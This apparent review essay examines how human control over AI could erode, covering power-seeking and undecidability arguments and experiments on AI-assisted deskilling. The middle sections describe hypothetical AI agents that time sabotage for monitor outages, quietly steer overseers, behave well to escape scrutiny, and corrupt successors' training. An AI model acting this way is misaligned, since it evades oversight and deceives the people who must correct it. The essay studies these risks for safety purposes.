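Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would not have to give anything up. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, but whether an agent should try for it depends on its chance of success and on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose an agent scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and expects 0.6 if it leaves things as they are, close to 1 if it wins near-absolute power, and 0 if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 60%. If it expects 0.95 from leaving things as they are, that threshold rises to about 95%.

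The thesis therefore predicts little about AI systems in a world where many strong parties keep one another in check, and more about a system with a good chance of overpowering everyone else. Handing more and more decisions to AI systems may improve those odds. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept anyone else's choice of pizza, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That seems right, so the thesis is more useful as a reason to test AI systems for power-seeking than as a forecast.

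### A program that does harm only if another program stops

If so much depends on the goals a system has learned, someone needs to check them, and the theorems about undecidability concern how far that is possible. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case within a finite time. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, is undecidable.

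Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used Turing's result to show that a perfect harm checker can't exist. Their proof supposes that somebody has built one:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise it never does.
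4. Run the harm checker on the new program. Its answer also settles whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Suppose, for example, that *T* searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stops if it finds one. To judge whether the new program is safe, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists. Running the program and watching it wouldn't be enough, because even if it had done no harm after a year, it might still do some later.

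Rice's theorem (1953) shows that the same limit applies to harm and to every other property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can determine whether two programs always do the same thing, or whether a program accepts exactly one password. Properties of a program's text, such as its length, are easy to check, but safety depends on what the program does. Alfonseca and colleagues add that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

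Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from harm to containment by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They also define containment strictly, requiring a control strategy to stop the machine whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise.

### Finite machines, new versions and chains of supervisors

Real computers are finite, so somebody could in principle check every state of one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts this for any single fixed system, but points out that the checking could take far more computation than anyone will ever have. Chess is also finite, for example, but nobody can search all of its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. He also uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to show that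 no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. A developer only needs a guarantee for the machines she is going to use, though, and a new one whenever she changes them.

Gumbau Mezquita's main extension concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He assumes a fixed rule that turns one program into the next and makes at least one safe program unsafe. He then asks which programs keep the same safety status after the rewrite. Keeping it is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can determine for every program whether its status will stay the same.

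From this he concludes that no procedure can predict whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after its next change, but his own example is a counterexample. A program in the example counts as safe if it answers every question, and the modification rule deletes every answer except the one to question 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, which makes the prediction trivial. The theorem still holds for this rule, but only because it also covers programs whose current safety is unknown. His conclusion is true of some other rules, such as one that requires each new version to first finish running whatever program the old version specifies. Whether people can foresee the effects of self-modification therefore depends on which modifications they allow. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem need not apply if developers restrict a system to a small, fixed set of changes.

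He also argues that having one AGI supervise another doesn't help. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches has blind spots, while one without blind spots would have to be an AGI that needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But his proof assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself, and people could leave the supervisor unchanged. A supervisor can also be much simpler than the system it supervises if that system has to supply a proof that each action is safe, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and points out that the system can't take a safe action if the proof is too long to check, which makes the system less useful but not harder to control.

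His result about testing is elementary. For any fixed schedule of tests, there is a sequence of systems that pass every test and misbehave just outside the tested range. He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen by accident. Randomly chosen tests would catch many ordinary faults. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests have less than a 1% chance of missing the fault. Random testing helps little if the dangerous inputs are extremely rare, or if the system behaves differently when somebody is testing it.

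### What the theorems leave people able to do

The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues applies to a program that sorts holiday photos as much as to a superintelligent machine, so it can't show that AI is unusually dangerous. It also can't show that control gets harder each year, because it rests on the halting problem, which was just as unsolvable in 1936. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without incident. They doubt that this kind of practical confidence will carry over to machines that learn and adapt. They may well be right, but the reason would be how such machines behave, not the theorem.

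The theorem also rules out only a checker that correctly labels every program safe or unsafe. A checker that can also answer "can't tell" need never be wrong. People who run only the programs it marks as safe will turn away some harmless ones. The strict definition of containment forbids this, but a cautious engineer might accept it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and draw a similarly limited conclusion, that the results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They list the claim that AI is uncontrollable as proved only "under degenerate conditions".

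Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, and recommend building systems that people can verify. Developers could start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They could also make sure that every system stops after a limited number of steps, so that somebody could, in principle, test every possible input. An ordinary neural network already stops this way each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed number of calculations.

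In practice there are far too many possible inputs to check. A 300-bit input, equivalent to fewer than forty characters of ordinary text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A "judge" program inspects the output and replaces it with a harmless default if it rejects it. Any system that always stops can have such a filter, which blocks every output the judge rejects.

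An AI agent complicates this because it runs the network repeatedly, and the loop may never end. Limiting the number of steps ensures that it ends, but a series of individually acceptable outputs may still add up to an unacceptable result unless the judge also examines the series as a whole.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already dismissed restricted systems as too limited for problems such as epidemics and climate change. No theorem settles how much usefulness people would have to give up. A more immediate difficulty is writing the judge, the program that defines which outputs are acceptable. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written it, and they acknowledge that this is the main obstacle in practice. The OpenAI team that built its product with Codex could easily write a judge that rejects code that fails its tests. But the engineers would have to work out what to look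 for before they could write one that rejects every security hole, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

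## How gradual erosion compares with the formal arguments

If someone found a security hole in the OpenAI team's product, it could illustrate any of the arguments so far. Codex may have made a mistake that no engineer still had the skill or time to catch, as the erosion argument predicts. Codex may have planted the hole to further a goal of its own, which is the worry behind the power-seeking theorems. Or the engineers may have wanted a procedure that finds every such hole in every program, but the undecidability theorems show that no such procedure can exist.

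| | Erosion | Power-seeking | Undecidability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need misaligned goals? | No | For harm, usually; the theorems cover goals of every kind | No |
| Does it need AI agents that pursue goals? | No, a reliable checking tool is enough | Yes | No, it covers any kind of program |
| Does it need abilities beyond the human? | No, cheaper or faster work is enough | Not for the incentive, but perhaps for success | Not for the limit on checking |
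| Does it need competition? | Not for lost skill, but often for the claim that people can't turn back | No | No |
| Does it need time to pass? | Yes | No | No |
| What would count against it? | People who practise less still find errors unaided, or cheap training keeps them able to | Capable agents that reliably accept shutdown, even in new situations | Useful systems that people can prove safe, which would make the limit unimportant in practice |
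| What remedy does it suggest? | Regular practice, spare staff and ways to work without AI | Better training of goals, tests for power-seeking and limits on access | Systems designed so that people can verify them |

The power-seeking column mostly concerns misaligned goals, but *The Veto Variable* argues that a system could undermine oversight even if its goal were human welfare. Such a system might quietly steer the few people who could overrule it, though it would not destroy the people it served. If 100 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion, they are one in 80 million of the people whose welfare it counts, so even a tiny expected benefit to everyone else could outweigh the harm to them. The argument assumes that the system adds up everyone's welfare and places no value on being corrected. A system that expected to make mistakes would have a reason not to interfere with its overseers.

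### Where "progressively" comes from

The undecidability theorems set the same limit whether a hospital automates only its appointment letters or all its work, so they can't explain why control would get harder as automation increases. More automation does mean more programs to check, but that is a problem of volume rather than undecidability.

Time seems to matter again for self-modifying systems, because each new version needs a new guarantee. If every version had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe version in 100 would be 63%. But the 1% would have to be estimated from evidence about real systems, because no theorem provides it.

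The power-seeking theorems describe an agent's incentives, which would be the same whether or not its human overseers were paying attention. However, lapsed oversight could weaken one of those incentives. In *The Veto Variable*, an agent's incentive to undermine human overrides depends on how likely people are to use them, so an agent has little to gain by disabling an override that nobody uses. People who stopped using their overrides would lose control without the agent having to disable them.

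Only the erosion argument describes how human control changes over time, and it applies even to AI that does exactly what people ask. But no theorem shows that control must keep declining, and the models give conflicting results on whether it would.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event. Without such an event, it is hard to say when control has been lost, but the slower pace may leave more time to respond. By contrast, Davidson warns in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that by the time an AI takeover is visibly under way, it may be too late to stop it.

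### Remedies that conflict

A company that fears sabotage by its AI agents will probably add AI monitors, because its staff can't read everything the agents produce. But the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* shows that good monitors give the company less reason to keep its staff in practice at checking the work themselves. The company would be safer from sabotage while the monitors worked but more exposed when they failed, unless it also set aside time for staff to check work without AI help.

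Gumbau Mezquita argues that every method of containing a general AI system sacrifices the system's freedom to change itself, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. A company with fast-moving competitors would probably prefer a weaker guarantee to slower checking or a less adaptable system.

Better alignment would directly address the danger from power-seeking, but Kulveit et al. and Mowshowitz think gradual disempowerment could happen anyway. One participant in the discussion around Mowshowitz's post disagreed, arguing that corrigibility would solve exactly this problem. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that helps people correct it and stay in charge. Corrigibility would probably solve part of the problem. A corrigible agent might warn an engineer that she was losing the ability to check its work, but her employer would still have to pay for the practice she needed.

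### Whether anything could refute the erosion argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who predict AI catastrophe offer no standard argument that a critic could answer. A similar complaint applies to the erosion argument, though their target is much broader. If a team does well with AI, a supporter can say that the good results hide fading skills, and if a company goes back to human staff, as Klarna did, that going back will be harder next time.

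*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It also warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

The claims about skill are specific enough to test. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and testing over time how well people find errors without it. They predict a decline only where the tool reduces practice and training enough. That condition could be used to excuse any negative result, but researchers can guard against this by recording practice and training separately. If people practised much less and still found errors just as well, skill might not fade in that task. If modest training prevented the decline, companies could use a better checking tool without losing the reserve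 of human skill.

Such a study would have to be large, because one person's test results are too imprecise to show the skill lost in a single period. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 75 reviewers, each judging 100 faulty and 100 sound changes in each test, to have a good chance of detecting the loss. Longer gaps between tests would make the loss easier to detect.

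*Verification Learning Theory* (2026), another model with testable predictions, addresses how to tell whether somebody checked an answer at all. Overruling an AI assistant's wrong answer doesn't prove that a person checked it. If there are three possible answers, somebody who merely distrusts the assistant and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. The paper therefore also uses signs of the checking itself, such as how long the person spent on the relevant evidence. Nobody has validated this measure yet.

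The thesis about society as a whole is harder to test. *Who's in Charge?* tracked signs of disempowerment in AI conversations that users had rated. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs became markedly more common from June 2025. But the rise could reflect a change in who was using AI or rating conversations, and people can hold distorted beliefs without losing their influence over an economy or a state. It is therefore fair to call the broad thesis vague, but much less fair to say the same of the models of skill. The formal arguments have a related problem, because no observation could refute a theorem, and evidence can only show whether real systems meet its conditions.

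### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

People who accept all these arguments could still worry about different outcomes. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, unlike a basketball coach, whose players consent to the coach's power and benefit from it. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good daily lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

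Bales focuses on AI systems that seize power and sets aside the possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and shape. Like Tarsney, he argues that one party can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Thorstad adds that the power in Turner and colleagues' theorem matches none of Bales's three senses, so the theorem alone doesn't show that an agent would cause any of these losses.

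Power-seeking could still end in any of the three losses. AI systems would have most reason to dominate people if they were in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where they were strong enough to overpower people but still had something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Force would also have to serve them better than trade. Incapacitation doesn't require such a balance. A system with vast goals could take the land and energy that people need without trying to control anyone, though a system with modest goals would have little reason to.

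The erosion argument leads most directly to disenfranchisement. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people remain wealthy, perhaps through investments or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. That would be incapacitation, and it could happen without any AI system seeking power over people. Undecidability doesn't cause any of these losses by itself, but it may leave people unable to rule them out.

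Mass incapacitation would clearly be a catastrophe, but disenfranchisement is harder to judge. Bales imagines people flourishing on Earth while having no say in the civilisation that AI systems build across the rest of the galaxy. Disenfranchisement would still remove a safeguard against extinction, because the people who now make many of the important decisions care whether humanity survives. Kulveit and colleagues would regard even a comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential.

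Much of what the erosion argument predicts is far less serious than what the formal arguments predict. OpenAI engineers who could no longer repair their own product, for example, could still go about their daily lives and vote.

### How erosion could help a misaligned system

One claim Bales lists in the case for expecting an AI takeover is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. The erosion argument explains why they might do so, and why they might then struggle to notice or correct a mistake.

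When human oversight weakens, a misaligned system needs less ability to get past it. Suppose an agent will try to slip a harmful change past human reviewers only if its chance of success is above 60%, and that sabotage is as easy to spot as an ordinary error. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when the automated checker fails, staff at the company with the middle checker catch half of all errors, so the agent would have a 50% chance and wouldn't try. Staff at the company with the best checker catch only 21.5%, so an agent with the same goals and abilities would have a 78.5% chance and would try.

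The agent would also have a reason to wait, because its chance is below 1% while the best checker works. Gan and Gan leave this out of their model by assuming that errors don't depend on how likely people are to catch them, but they point out that a strategic attacker would attack at the start of an outage. They also note that some safety protocols send suspicious outputs to human auditors and assume that an audit always reveals an attack. If the auditors lose skill, such a protocol becomes less safe even if its monitor and audit budget stay the same. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise criticises a safety argument for assuming, without enough evidence, that people will oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee human employees.

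The more a company depends on an AI system, the more it loses by switching the system off. If a catastrophe would do the company 100 times as much harm as a shutdown, it should shut the system down once it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If dependence makes a shutdown 30 times as harmful, the company will wait until the chance is above 30%. Weaker oversight also leaves it with less evidence for estimating that chance.

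*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) predicts a similar pressure on companies that automate their own AI research. Suppose a project has five stages of 20 days each, and AI agents can do any stage in one day. Automating the first stage shortens the project from 100 days to 81, making it about 1.2 times as fast. Once agents do four of the stages, automating the last shortens the project from 24 days to 5, making it nearly five times as fast. The last human stage is therefore the most tempting to automate, and it may well be the one where somebody decides whether the result is safe to use.

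Pistillo and colleagues also describe a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents corrupt the training of their successors or sabotage the tests that would expose them. Such a cycle would make AI progressively harder to control in the strongest sense, because each generation could be misaligned and more capable than the last. The training loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe might contribute to this cycle even without sabotage, if developers trained new models on the approvals of tired overseers.

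### What the combined argument must still prove

The combined argument requires showing that at least one system with significant access has harmful goals and would act on them. Weak oversight alone doesn't establish this. The misalignment cycle also requires a misaligned system to aim for successors that share its goals, and to be able to produce them without anyone noticing.

Weak oversight and misaligned goals would also have to occur together. People tend to relax their oversight of systems with good records. If those records are a reliable guide to safety, the least supervised systems will usually be the safest, and treating the two risks as independent will exaggerate the danger. But a misaligned system might behave well to get people to stop watching it, so they couldn't tell from its record alone whether it was aligned.

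The argument from gradual erosion also needs a reason why AI monitors would not make up for weaker human oversight. One possible reason is that the monitored systems may have helped build the monitors, but a company could use monitors from another developer instead.

Finally, people would have to be unable to recover in time. A failed attempt at sabotage would alarm them, and they would probably check more carefully for a while. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the staff of the company with the best checker catch 62.6% of errors after five periods of retraining. That recovery might stop an agent that needed many harmful changes to succeed, but it would come too late if the agent needed only one.

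## Experiments on AI assistance and human skill

The models of declining skill assume that people learn less from work they hand over to a machine. Randomised trials have begun to test this.

### After ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials, each lasting about 15 minutes, with a total of 1,222 participants in the United States. In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, one group could consult GPT-5, while a control group had no assistant. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the paper treats skipping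 as giving up because there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, revised design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could supply the answers. In the second trial, they based exclusions on an unaided pretest and gave the control group a sidebar that also disappeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (about 0.2 standard deviations). The gap in skipping was small enough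 to be due to chance, so the evidence that people did worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more.

The AI group may have done worse because they had less practice, not because they lost a skill. The control group had just worked through about a dozen problems by themselves, and were shown the correct solution after each mistake. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

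That comparison isn't randomised, because people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had help from AI. People who avoided the assistant were probably more able or more motivated than the pretest showed. A similar difference could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

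In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar fractions experiment with 704 people in the United Kingdom. Their assistant offered only guidance unless a participant explicitly asked for the full answer, and fewer than 40% of those with ordinary access ever asked. The ordinary-access group later solved 62% of the test problems alone, compared with 65% for people who never had AI. That difference could easily be chance, but with about 140 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so the result is also compatible with the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found.

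### Learning to program and learning mathematics

Programmers who check AI-written code have to understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them write code. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

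The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The difference is about 0.74 standard deviations, much larger than in the fractions trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference may have been due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by making mistakes. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, some of which they could fix only by understanding how Trio works, while the median AI user ran into one.

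Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code and scored 39% on average. Another four started with questions but then delegated all the code, and scored 35%. Four who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code scored lowest, at 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and three who asked for explanations along with code averaged 68%. Two people who let the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked scored 86%.

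The groups were too small to establish which approach is best, and better programmers may simply ask better questions. Full delegation was fastest, at 19.5 minutes, compared with 22 to 24 minutes for the three approaches associated with high scores. A manager who looked only at completed tasks would therefore have favored full delegation.

Better evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that randomised the kind of help given to nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. They came from about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a guided tutor based on the same model, with instructions meant to get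 students to engage with a problem instead of just giving them the solution. A third group had no AI.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor than without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. (This is a relative fall, whereas the programmers' gap was 17 points, or about 25% in relative terms.) The guided tutor largely prevented this harm. But as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, its users didn't do significantly better on the exam than students without AI, despite their much higher practice scores. According to Maier and colleagues' summary of the study, the students with the open chatbot also didn't realise that they had learned less.

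Park and colleagues used this 17% loss to estimate how fast people forget when they delegate. But the students were still learning the material, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten more. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how quickly an experienced person's skill would fade.

### Changing how people ask for help

A guided tutor works only if students can't easily get the answers elsewhere. Maier and colleagues tried two ways to reduce requests for full answers while keeping those answers available. The first gave participants feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The second awarded 10 points for a correct answer if the participant had used no AI or only guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

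Feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer. People who received it later solved about 66% of the test problems alone, compared with 60% for those who had AI but no feedback, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The points had no detectable effect on either measure. They made people use the assistant less often, but those who used it still mostly asked for full answers. The points weren't worth any money, so a cash bonus might have worked better.

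People who were less confident that they could do the task without AI requested far more full answers. This fits the assumption that people delegate more as their skill falls, which produces a tipping point in the models by Park and colleagues and by Huang and Vishnoi. But it is only a correlation, and low confidence isn't the same as low skill. After requesting one full answer, participants without feedback requested the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with feedback. Feedback may therefore weaken a habit of delegating, at least during an experiment.

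Guidance also looked promising in *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduates in a statistics course. Students who used AI with guidance scored 23 points higher on one unaided quiz than those without AI, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 39 points. The differences on the final exam could have been due to chance.

### Accepting wrong answers

Overseers also need to reject a machine's mistakes while they are using it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some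 participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

Participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that accuracy dropped to about 31% when the advice was faulty, but access to the chatbot still made people more confident. People who enjoy hard thinking or are good at solving unfamiliar problems were more likely to resist the faulty advice.

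Following advice from a system that is usually right can be sensible. To try to rule this out as the reason people follow AI advice, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, made the advice almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them.

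In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. When participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice less often and did somewhat better, getting 17% right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined still fell from 35% to 1%.

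These results don't entirely rule out that participants' trust was sensible, because they didn't know the advice was bad. They may have relied on their experience of better systems, and the stronger models Marcoccia and colleagues tried got most of the questions right. Participants also had little to check the advice against except their memory of a film, whereas an engineer can run a test. But the fall in "I don't know" answers is worrying for oversight, because a reviewer who feels sure of an answer is unlikely to ask a colleague for help.

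Professionals can make the same mistake with more realistic work. Tsipursky describes a study in which 758 knowledge workers did consulting tasks. AI made them faster and better at 18 tasks chosen to suit it, but people with AI were 19% less likely to correctly solve one problem chosen because AI would get it wrong.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", such as having people decide before they see a machine's advice, can reduce overreliance on that advice.

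These experiments on wrong answers measure automation bias, and none of them shows that anyone lost a skill. If automation bias were the only problem, people would recover their judgement as soon as the machine's advice was gone.

### People who kept what they learned

The best-known contrary evidence comes from a company that gave customer support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. In a study of 5,172 agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% or more among the least experienced or skilled. Tsipursky reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of this gain during outages. Newer agents also began to communicate more like the company's best ones.

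He suggests that agents learned from the assistant because they could revise its suggestion, see how the customer reacted, and try again with the next customer. A student who copies a solution gets no such practice. This is plausible, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly. A good reply to a customer may also be easier to learn by example than a method for solving equations. Outages also provide weaker evidence than a randomised test of unaided work.

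In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. An assistant based on GPT-4.1 raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations among people with more education and by 1.24 among people with less. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI, and the whole exercise took about 21 minutes. On those questions, people who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and among the less educated they did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

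This seems to conflict with the fractions trials, but the follow-up was very different. It asked participants to explain the cause of the problem they had just worked on and to recall details of the case. They could do this by repeating a good diagnosis they had read from the AI, whereas participants who copied the answer to one fraction problem still had to solve the next. Cruces and colleagues don't treat the follow-up as a general test of skill formation. They also paid people according to performance, up to about $18, while Liu and colleagues paid a fixed fee, which gave their participants less reason to persist once the assistant was gone.

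Effort also mattered in Argentina. Heavy users of the assistant did well on the main task whether or not they worked hard themselves, but in the follow-up they did much better only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. Participants chose how hard to work, so this is again a correlation.

Several other studies found neither harm nor benefit to skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but did not detectably change their later unaided performance. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies that found higher productivity with AI and no significant effect on learning. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024), which draws on field data and two laboratory experiments, also found that the effect on students' learning depends on how they use the AI. An average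 effect near zero could therefore include some people who learned more and others who learned less.

### Short trials, mostly with learners

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and tested people straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect they measured would last until the next day.

A few studies cover longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study over several weeks in which people became less accurate on new problems immediately after using AI. Their accuracy before each session's AI help did not detectably improve either, so the assisted work had apparently taught them little. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics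 platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students gained. It relied on differences in how easily students could hand a problem to AI and how closely they were supervised, which is weaker evidence than random assignment.

Most participants were also learning something, so the trials mainly test whether people fail to acquire a skill, not whether they lose one they already have. The results are therefore more relevant to the shortage of future experts that Catalini and colleagues predict than to the experienced operators Bainbridge worried about. Still, programmers with seven or more years of coding experience also scored lower with AI, because Trio was new to them. The engineers who oversee Codex are in a similar position whenever it writes code they haven't seen before.

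Most evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from field studies, including the disputed study of endoscopists. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity during essay writing, but their study can't fill this gap. Brain activity is only weak evidence of lost skill and, as Liu and colleagues note, the sample was small.

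Almost no experiment directly tests whether people can catch an AI system's mistakes. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest, but they covered a library that participants had first seen less than an hour earlier. The studies of wrong advice used short questions with a single answer rather than an AI agent's work over many steps, and participants hadn't spent months relying on the system. Nobody has randomly assigned engineers to work with or without an agent like Codex for a year and then asked them to find a security hole it had introduced. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because composing a question at least makes the user think about the task.

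## Records from medicine, aviation and nuclear power

Experienced doctors and pilots have worked with automation far longer than any of the experiments lasted. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators also require people to stay in practice.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer afterwards or to die of it.

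*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used the system only on some days. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms.

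The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because their patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases, so the patients may have differed in other ways. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the AI made up for only part of a decline in the doctors' own performance.

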